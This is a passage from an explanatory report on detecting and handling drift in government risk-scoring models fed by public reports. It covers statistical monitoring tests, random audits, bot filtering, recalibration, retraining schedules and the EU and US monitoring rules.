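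Once outcomes start to arrive, the operator can watch the errors themselves. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would look harmless one at a time. Suppose inspectors check 100 randomly chosen reports each week and the model normally gets 10 of them wrong. The office subtracts an allowance of 12 from each week's errors and adds the result to a running total, which never drops below zero:

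S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + errors − 12)

It raises an alarm when the total passes 12. If there are 14, 15, 14, 16 and 15 errors in five successive weeks, the total rises to 2, 5, 7, 11 and then 14, so the alarm comes in the fifth week. No single week would have stood out, because chance often moves the weekly count by 3 and occasionally by 6. A smaller allowance or a lower limit catches drift sooner but gives more false alarms.

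Many software libraries include detectors that monitor a stream of right and wrong predictions in this way, but recent comparisons reach different conclusions about which are reliable. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026) found that the detector DDM gave few false alarms, while ADWIN was the best at finding true changes but more prone to false alarms. In *What Changed* (2026), DDM gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried, and ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in a standard simulated stream. Detectors that worked without false alarms on steady data still reacted to pure covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their link to the outcome does not, and so wrongly signalled that the model needed retraining. The paper's own detector made no mistakes on these simulated streams, but its developers also designed the test.

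An agency can test a drift detector on its own past records, but the way it sets the alarm threshold can make the results misleading. An analyst may shuffle the records to create data without drift and set the threshold on those. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), researchers did this and then ran the same data in its original order. On two of the data streams, the probability of a false alarm was between 68% and 99%, because the characteristics of cases in each class really were drifting. Raising the thresholds removed the false alarms, but the detectors then had almost no power to find the extra change that the researchers had introduced. If wording is always changing, an operator can't tell from an alarm which kind of shift has occurred.

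Checking again and again also creates false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on a fresh sample every month, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a sequential test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. It has three parts:

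- U, an upper limit for the model's error rate on the original population, from a sample with known outcomes.
- ε, the increase in error that the operator is prepared to tolerate.
- L, a lower limit for the error rate since deployment, recalculated as outcomes come in. Its construction makes it likely to stay below the true rate at every moment, not just at one chosen in advance.

The alarm sounds when L, the lower bound on the model's error rate in use, exceeds U + ε, the upper bound on its original error rate plus the increase the operator tolerates. Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 original cases and the operator tolerates another 5 percentage points. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulated example, a sample of 1,000 added a margin of about 2.5 points. With that margin, U would be 12.5% and L would have to exceed 17.5%. An error rate that settled at 16% would be higher than the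 operator wanted but would probably never set off the alarm. A larger original sample would bring the threshold closer to 15%.

Unlike the tests on inputs, this one mostly ignores harmless changes. In an experiment that distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, only shifting the digits within the frame consistently harmed the model's performance, although it was arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye. The test flagged that distortion and mostly did not flag the others.

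The test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect drift. If the error is 10% for twelve months and then 20% for three, the average is still only 12%. One remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals, so that earlier results don't hide a recent rise in error. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a change-detection method to the same problem, and its expected delay in detecting harm is shorter when the harm is larger.

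The test remains valid when outcomes arrive late and in batches, but it can't start until the first batch arrives. If inspections take three months, the earliest warning will come after three months. The outcomes must also be typical of all the cases. If inspectors close the easy cases first, the earliest results will make the model look better than it is.

### When staff trust the score

When staff act on a score, they can change the outcome it predicted and so hide its errors. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies hospital models that predict what will happen to a patient without extra treatment. As with the child welfare calls, these predictions can be checked only in cases where staff did not intervene.

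The more doctors trust the score, the fewer high-scoring patients they leave untreated. Suppose 100 high-scoring patients arrive each month, and detecting that their scores are wrong requires 100 untreated patients. That takes two months if doctors treat half of them, but 20 months if they treat 95%.

Feng and colleagues propose monitoring calibration at each score instead of overall accuracy. If doctors use only the score to decide whom to treat, the untreated patients who scored 30% are typical of everyone who scored 30%, even if few went untreated. The method also works if doctors use information that isn't on record, as long as the resulting bias at each score stays the same over time. It adds up the gaps between outcomes and predictions from every possible starting date, and raises an alarm when the largest total passes a limit. The limit comes from simulated outcomes in which calibration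 has not changed.

In simulations where the scores had become inaccurate mostly for high-risk patients, the change took longer to detect when doctors trusted the scores more. A rival method gave more weight to the rare high-risk patients who went untreated, but it never detected the change when trust was high, even though the researchers gave it the true probability of treatment. Trust delays detection less when the errors are mainly among low-risk patients, because doctors don't treat them anyway.

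They also tried the method on a real model that predicted nausea after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the method raised an alarm in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery, so a real decline in performance is plausible. But the researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, and nobody knows when any decline began, so the example doesn't show how quickly the method detects one.

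The same reasoning applies to a child welfare score that predicts risk without an investigation. When a score predicts what an inspector will find, selective labels leave outcomes missing for low-scoring buildings rather than high-scoring ones. The more people trust such a score, the more its mistakes about low-scoring buildings go unnoticed.

### What random checks buy

The most dependable answer is to check some cases at random, whatever their score. Statisticians can calculate the precision of such an audit sample in advance. If the model is right about a share p of cases and inspectors check n of them, the margin of error is about

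1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 checks and 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/400), or about 3 points either way. With 100 checks it is about 6 points, and with 1,600 it is about 1.5. The total number of cases hardly matters, so a large city needs no more checks than a small one. The calculation is the same whether the shift was in the inputs, the prevalence or the link between them.

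But the agency may need to know what share of serious reports the model catches more than it needs to know overall accuracy. In the triage office, where 5% of reports are serious, 400 random checks would include only about 20 serious ones. The margin of error for the share caught would be about 18 percentage points, so one audit could easily fail to distinguish the original 80% from the later 60%. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 5,000 checks. The drop from 80% to 60% would lower overall accuracy by only one point, which 400 checks can't detect either.

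Rare groups have the same difficulty. If a group makes up 2% of cases, a random sample of 400 will include about eight of them. If the model is right about half of these, the margin of error is about 35 percentage points. The office can draw a separate sample from the group, where 96 checks would reduce the margin to 10 points. A random sample of all cases would need about 4,800 checks to include 96 from the group.

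An office that does this must then weight each group's accuracy by the group's true share of cases. Suppose the model is right about 360 of 400 ordinary cases and 48 of the 96 in the rare group. Pooling them gives 408/496, or 82%, which exaggerates the problem. Weighting them gives 89.2%, as in the earlier example. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* that monitoring each subgroup is more sensitive than monitoring the average, but it needs more data to set a threshold for each group, and the analyst must allow for the extra tests.

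Someone also has to think of a group before it can be sampled separately. Reviewing the cases that an old-or-new classifier rates most likely to be new is a good way to find candidate groups, and this may be the best use of that test on public reports.

Inspectors' mistakes also limit the accuracy of audits, as the disagreements between Washington's two rat inspection teams showed. If an audit relies on a single visit, some apparent model errors will be mistakes by the inspector.

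The equivalent check for a tool that sorts consultation responses takes little work. A person can label 400 randomly chosen responses and compare their labels with the tool's, without waiting for any outcome. This shows how well the tool sorts responses, but not what people who didn't respond think.

The same gap affects any audit that draws only on reported cases. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 buildings have broken heating, and tenants in 50 of those complain. Even if an audit of the complaints showed that the model scored all 50 correctly, the agency would know nothing about the other 50 buildings with broken heating. To estimate how many cases go unreported, it has to sample from a list of all buildings. If inspectors visited 400 of the 950 buildings where nobody complained, they would expect to find about 21 with broken heating, and could estimate that roughly 30 to 70 cases went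 unreported.

Repeating that audit can separate a change in conditions from a change in reporting. After the publicity campaign raises complaints from 50 to 80, a new sample of 400 buildings without complaints would include only about nine with broken heating, down from 21. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and it implies about 20 unreported cases instead of 50. The total is still about 100, so the city would know that tenants were reporting more of the cases, not that there were more cases. From the complaints alone, it could have concluded that heating had got much worse.

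## What can an operator do about drift?

An operator can change the input, the model, or how staff use the scores. Controls at intake can keep out false or repeated submissions, but they also change who reports. If the operator has the right data, changes to the model can correct for a new mix of cases or a new relationship between input and outcome. Changing how staff use the scores can limit the harm from inaccurate scores, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

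### Controls at intake

Linking duplicate reports is the mildest control, because it requires nothing extra from the people who report. If ten neighbours report the same fallen tree, a model that uses the number of complaints as a feature should count one problem instead of ten. Staff should link the extra reports to the first one but not delete them, because how quickly they arrive can indicate the reporting rate. They should also match reports by place and type of problem, not by wording, because two tenants with different broken boilers may copy the same template, and someone can use a language model to describe one invented fault in a hundred ways.

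A structured form replaces free text with fixed questions, such as the indoor temperature and how long the heating has been off. This removes the concept shift that occurs when AI tools change the wording of complaints but not the facts. However, a script can easily tick boxes, as the bots in the UK vaping consultation did. A form also has no box for problems its designers didn't expect, so the first reports of smoking e-bike batteries may be filed under "other". Switching forms also shifts the input, because the model learned from the old form. An office could randomly assign half its users to each form for a few weeks to see how the same mix of problems looks on both.

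Rate limits need identity checks, because a script can get around a limit of, say, 20 reports per person by inventing new senders. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services, and note that over 100 jurisdictions already have some form of it. But rate limits don't stop real people from sending longer or more complex submissions.

A strict limit would also block reports from some of the most useful reporters, such as the Boston residents who look after their street. Sometimes it is better to limit how much one person's reports count in the training data. The police force whose model learned that children go missing at 10pm could have counted one mother's calls as a single case, without discouraging her from ringing.

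A fee for submissions deters anyone who expects to gain less than the fee, whether or not their submission is true. A company with a lot of money at stake may pay it when a tenant reporting a cold bedroom won't. Many jurisdictions also prohibit fees for welfare applications.

### What governments have done so far

Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, often with something as mild as guidance on using AI. The more substantial responses were of three kinds, which can overlap:

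| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 14 | Japanese authorities blocked some IP addresses from a public consultation |
| Small changes to the service | 13 | South Korea introduced a way to check that case numbers in court filings are genuine |
| AI tools for staff | 21 | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates |

An agency can add friction quickly, even during a surge. The Australian government cited a wave of AI-generated submissions when it considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. A narrower Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations. This removed their incentive to file objections in bulk but left residents free to object.

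Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to be enough in most cases, mainly because similar ones worked in earlier surges. They did not measure whether the responses in their dataset worked. Success here means that an office can cope with its workload, which is different from having accurate scores.

Friction, such as an identity check, deters poorer, less digitally skilled and otherwise vulnerable people more than others, so it changes the input again. Suppose two districts each have 100 broken boilers, and tenants in each report half of them. The city then introduces an identity check, and the reporting rate falls to 45% in the richer district and 30% in the poorer one. A model trained on the new reports would estimate that the richer district has 50% more broken boilers.

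Filters that reject suspected bots don't burden every respondent, but they miss some bots and reject some people. If 3,000 bots and 1,000 people respond to a consultation, and a filter catches 95% of the bots and wrongly rejects 2% of the people, 150 bots and 980 people remain, so bots still make up 13% of the responses. The 20 rejected people may not be typical, since a filter based on IP addresses is more likely to reject people who share a connection, for example in a library.

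### Recalibrating the scores

The smallest change to the model is to keep its weights and adjust the final scores. The odds correction does this when only prevalence has changed. With an audit sample, an office can fit a more general adjustment:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

Changing a moves all the scores up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. The odds correction is the special case where b is 1. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25, which suits a model whose scores have become too extreme.

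Recalibration needs far fewer outcomes than a new model would because it estimates only two numbers. But the sample has to include low-scoring cases, and serious cases may still be scarce. If an operator checks 400 reports at random and finds that 20 are serious, the estimated odds that a report is serious are uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

Recalibration can correct for label shift, but it leaves the cases in the same order, so it can't fix a bad ranking. In the triage example, recalibration after the change in wording could give the correct risks of 24% for flagged reports and 2.3% for unflagged ones, but the office would still miss 40 serious hazards a month if it kept checking the same reports.

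Recalibrated scores can also be correct on average but wrong for each group that sends reports. In the gas-smell example, recalibration would lower the score to the true average of 24%, which is far too low for managers' reports and slightly too high for residents'. To correct the two groups separately, the office would have to start recording who sends each report.

### Reweighting past cases

Reweighting deals with covariate shift. The developer trains the model again on the old cases, but counts each one according to how much more or less common cases like it have become:

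w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In the earlier example, potholes fell from 80% of reports to 40%, and loose cables rose from 20% to 40%. An old pothole report therefore gets a weight of 0.5 and an old cable report a weight of 2. E-bike battery reports rose from 0% to 20%, so the formula divides by zero and reweighting can't help with them.

When cases have many features, the developer can estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new ones. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a case a probability c of being new, the weight is c/(1 − c), so a case with a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 4.

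Large weights make the data less informative. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Suppose 10 of 1,000 old reports were about batteries, and the share of battery reports rises from 1% to 20%. To match the new share, each battery report gets a weight of 20 and each of the others about 0.8, so the 1,000 reports carry about as much information as 215 equally weighted ones. If an inspector got one of the ten battery reports wrong, that mistake also counts 20 times.

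### Combining reports with inspections

Recalibration and reweighting both start from reported cases, so they leave out problems that nobody reports. To estimate these, a developer has to model the problems separately from people's habits of reporting them.

Balachandar and colleagues built a model of New York with two linked parts. The first predicts the inspection rating for each neighbourhood and type of problem, using information from adjacent neighbourhoods as well. The second predicts whether anyone will send a report in a given week:

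P(report) = σ(α × rating + θ · X)

Here X is a list of the neighbourhood's characteristics, such as income and population density, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. In places that inspectors have rated, the model compares the ratings with the reports to estimate α and θ, which describe how reporting depends on conditions and on who lives there. Elsewhere, it uses its own predicted rating with the same α and θ. If two neighbourhoods have equally bad streets but one reports less, the model can attribute the difference to reporting behaviour.

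The data combine 9.6 million reports on 139 types of problem with 1.04 million inspections covering five types, including streets, parks and rodents. The team trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six, and repeated this for 13 overlapping periods. The predicted ratings had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real ones, compared with 0.10 for a model trained on reports alone.

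Most of this gain seems to come from the inspections, not from combining them with reports. When the team removed many of the ratings from the training data, adding reports clearly helped with rodents but made little difference for the other four types. For the 134 types with no inspections, the model uses the average reporting behaviour from the five that have them, and there are no real ratings to test whether this works.

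The version they tested also predicts the same ratings and reporting rates for every week, so an operator would have to refit it regularly to follow drift. If a publicity campaign then doubled reports while inspection ratings stayed the same, the refitted model could attribute the rise to people reporting more often. This depends on inspectors continuing to visit places that nobody has complained about.

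Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, look for unreported floods without using any inspections. They rely on the fact that floods tend to affect neighbouring areas together. In their model, the chance that a census tract has flooded, given what happened in the tracts next to it, is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

where S is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones. For Hurricane Ida, which hit New York in September 2021, they estimated θ₁ at 0.15. If θ₀ is −0.2 (an invented value), a tract with six flooded neighbours has an 80% chance of having flooded, and one with six dry neighbours has a 10% chance.

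If nobody in the tract reports a flood, the chance of a flood falls by an amount that depends on the local reporting rate. Suppose the chance is 80% before considering reports. If people there report 80% of floods, the lack of a report lowers it to 44%. If they report only 20%, it falls only to 76%, and the city should probably still send someone.

The team fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had reported flooding. They then tested how well it predicted which tracts would report over the following week. Its AUC was 0.68, a modest improvement on 0.65 for a simple count of how many neighbours had reported and 0.63 for a standard spatial model. Allowing reporting rates to vary with demographics didn't raise the AUC, but the tracts the model then selected for inspection, the 100 highest-ranked without a report, had residents who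 were more representative of the population in race and education.

Checking predictions against later reports is an imperfect test of a method meant to find unreported floods, because a correct prediction counts as an error when a tract floods and nobody reports it. In simulations where the true floods were known, the model had an AUC of 0.64 and the alternatives had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, but the simulated floods followed the model's own assumptions.

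One of those assumptions is that every report is true. A single false report sets the model's estimated probability that a tract has flooded to 100% and raises the estimates for the tracts around it. An agency that expects bots to submit reports would need to filter those reports out first or change this part of the model.

### When to retrain

If the link between input and outcome has changed, the model usually needs new outcomes. How often to retrain depends on the cost of retraining and the cost of waiting. Suppose retraining takes K staff-hours, including the inspections that supply the new outcomes, and every month of age adds c wasted hours to the office's monthly total. If the office retrains every T months, the average monthly cost is K/T + cT/2, which is lowest when

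T = √(2K/c)

With K = 200 and c = 4, the best interval is 10 months. If the model declines four times as fast, the best interval only halves, to 5 months.

K can be large. Xiong and colleagues say that hospitals can rarely retrain a model repeatedly because of the cost of expert labelling, the computing needed for retraining and regulatory hurdles. The formula also assumes a steady decline, but public input can change overnight. An office should therefore test its model after every new app, form, law or publicity campaign, whatever the schedule.

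Frequent retraining can't overcome a long wait for outcomes. The Colorado child welfare model predicts removal from home within two years, so a version trained in December 2026 would have complete outcomes only for calls up to December 2024. Even monthly retraining would leave out calls from a reporting channel that opened in 2025. The county could use newer calls by predicting removal within six months instead, but the model would then not cover children who come to harm more slowly.

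### How much old data to keep

A longer training window supplies more cases, but the older ones may be misleading. Suppose the risk for one kind of complaint is about 20% and has been rising by 2 percentage points a year. An office estimates next year's risk by averaging the outcomes from the past few years. The table shows its typical error in percentage points, combining the error from out-of-date cases with the sampling error:

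| Years of data used | Error with 100 complaints a year | Error with 1,000 complaints a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The smaller office does best with two years of data and the larger one with a single year. When an office has plenty of recent cases, including old ones helps little and still adds error.

Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, found some evidence of this in education records. They used data on 1.3 million students at 23 US community colleges to predict whether first-year students would return the following autumn. They tested each model on students who started in 2021 and gradually extended the training data back from 2020 to 2010. The older data made little difference at some colleges and helped modestly at others. At the rest, accuracy rose at first and then fell as older data were added.

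Yao and colleagues found no clear relationship between concept shift and accuracy across all the training sets. In the largest third of the sets, however, more concept shift was associated with a lower AUC. They split the data by size only after finding no overall effect, so this result is suggestive, but we would expect it from the table. Their simulations also support it, since a longer window eventually reduced accuracy when the link changed but not when only the mix of cases changed.

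Old data can also make a model less fair. In another simulation, the link changed for only one of two groups. As the window grew, the model fitted the stable group better and the changing group worse. In the college data, the gap in AUC between groups of students was larger where concept shift had affected them more unequally, although no group was consistently worse off. Risk scores based on public reports could become less fair in the same way if, for instance, young renters switch to an app and describe problems differently while older homeowners keep phoning.

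A developer can copy Yao and colleagues' test to find how far back training data remain useful, by setting aside the most recent cases with known outcomes, training models on windows of different lengths, and comparing the models on those cases, both overall and for each group. Yao and colleagues have no method for working this out in advance. The test finds the window that would have worked best last year, which may not suit next year if something changes suddenly.

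A very short window has its own cost. Xiong and colleagues' suicide-risk models that used one year of data lost accuracy faster than those that used all the available data. Their alternative method is a compromise between the two:

1. Fit a separate model for each past period and one for the current period.
2. Mix these models in different proportions, and keep the mixtures that still work reasonably well on recent cases set aside for the purpose.
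3. Treat each remaining mixture as a possible future, and choose the model whose worst performance across these futures is best.

This slowed the decline in performance on the hospital data, but it protects only if future data resemble some mixture of past and present data. A surge in AI-written complaints may not resemble anything in the old records.

### Keeping bots out of the next model

False submissions can affect scores long after they stop arriving, because they may become training data. In the housing office example, a script's invented complaints cut the share of complaints that inspectors could confirm from 60% to 30%. If the office retrains its model on those results and the script then stops, the true figure returns to 60%, and the model underestimates the risk to real tenants until the office retrains it again.

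The error runs in the opposite direction if the office trains its model to predict complaints, because invented complaints then count as bad outcomes and raise the scores of the buildings they name. Bots could also supply most of the training examples for a tool that sorts consultation responses. They sent 76% of the responses in the vaping consultation, so a developer who trained a tool on the unfiltered file would have fitted it mainly to copies of one opinion.

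An office should remove suspected bot submissions from both the training data and the queue, but keep them in a separate file with the reason for each rejection. If it later finds that a filter rejected reports from real people, it can put them back. It can also train the model with and without the doubtful cases and compare the scores. If they differ a lot, staff should check a random sample of those cases before relying on either version.

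### Declining to score unfamiliar cases

If a kind of report was rare or absent in the training data, the model can leave it unscored and pass it to a person. Similarly, Allegheny County's child welfare tool showed no score for 7.5% of referrals in the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, because there was too little information about the family.

Declining to score unusual reports helps with new kinds of input, but not when the link between reports and outcomes has changed. In the example with potholes, cables and batteries, the overall error rate was 26%. If the office declines to score battery reports, the error rate on the rest is 20%. Most of the remaining errors involve loose cables, for which the error rate had risen from 20% to 35%. Cables are familiar, so the model would still score them under a rule that excludes only unusual cases.

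Withholding scores also leaves staff with a fifth of all reports to assess by hand. If they are too busy and treat a missing score as a low one, they will consistently underrate the high-risk reports in that group, which is no better than using unreliable scores. Unscored reports need their own queue and a deadline.

### Can staff catch wrong scores?

Because of a fault in the Allegheny tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, and call workers saw scores that left out part of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions between August 2016 and December 2017.

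Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

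Workers were less good at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest scores, an inflated score made no clear difference to how often they investigated.

These results are encouraging about computer faults, but they provide little evidence about drift. The workers could look up the correct family records and knew what the caller had said, and most of the errors were small. If a new law or a new group of callers changes what a familiar record means, staff won't find the problem by looking up the record. Experienced staff may even make the same mistake as the model, because they learned from the same past cases.

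The workers had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired after the tool arrived may not check its scores as well. An agency could maintain this skill by having staff assess some cases before they see the score, which would also show how often their assessments differ from it.

Grimon and Mills add evidence from a randomised trial that discretion is useful even when a score works as intended. Teams in the Colorado county consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions and were free to ignore it. They estimate that teams using the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that forcing teams to investigate the highest-scoring cases would not have improved the results. They did not test what happens when the scores become less accurate.

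### Withdrawing the model

An operator should stop using a score if it no longer does better than a simple alternative, such as taking reports in order of arrival or ranking buildings by past violations. Google Flu Trends would have failed this test, since a projection from older official figures had smaller errors. The operator should choose the alternative, and decide how much better the score must be, before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the model. It also has to keep the alternative usable by maintaining the old procedure and retaining staff who know it.

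Some public bodies have stopped using these tools, though not necessarily because they measured drift. Grimon and Mills cite Oregon, which dropped its child welfare algorithm in 2022, as an example of states holding back from using such tools over concerns about bias. An agency can also stop using a model for one task and keep it for another. For instance, it can drop a fixed threshold but still use the scores to order a list.

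### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act will make monitoring compulsory for many risk scores. According to the summary in Standard Intelligence's *Post-market monitoring*, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout the system's lifetime. The provider is usually the developer, but a city that builds its own model can also be one.

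The dates changed in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and prioritising emergency calls.
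- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products, which is hard to reconcile with the second date. For most public agencies, the relevant date is December 2027. Some of the scores in the earlier examples, such as those for potholes or rat burrows, may not count as high-risk.

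Agencies that use a high-risk system must also monitor how it works and, as far as they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. That condition leaves a large gap for public input, because an agency controls its form and filters but not who reports. Technical standards could clarify what adequate monitoring involves, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

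In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply. They must keep testing these systems after deployment, including for changes in the data or the context of use, and stop using any that don't meet the requirements unless they obtain a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind states, counties or cities, which run most of the American systems described here.

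The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation. The framework calls for monitoring systems in use, planning for appeals and human overrides, and having a way to switch off a system that no longer performs as intended. It sets no limit on how much accuracy a model may lose, so each operator has to choose its own.
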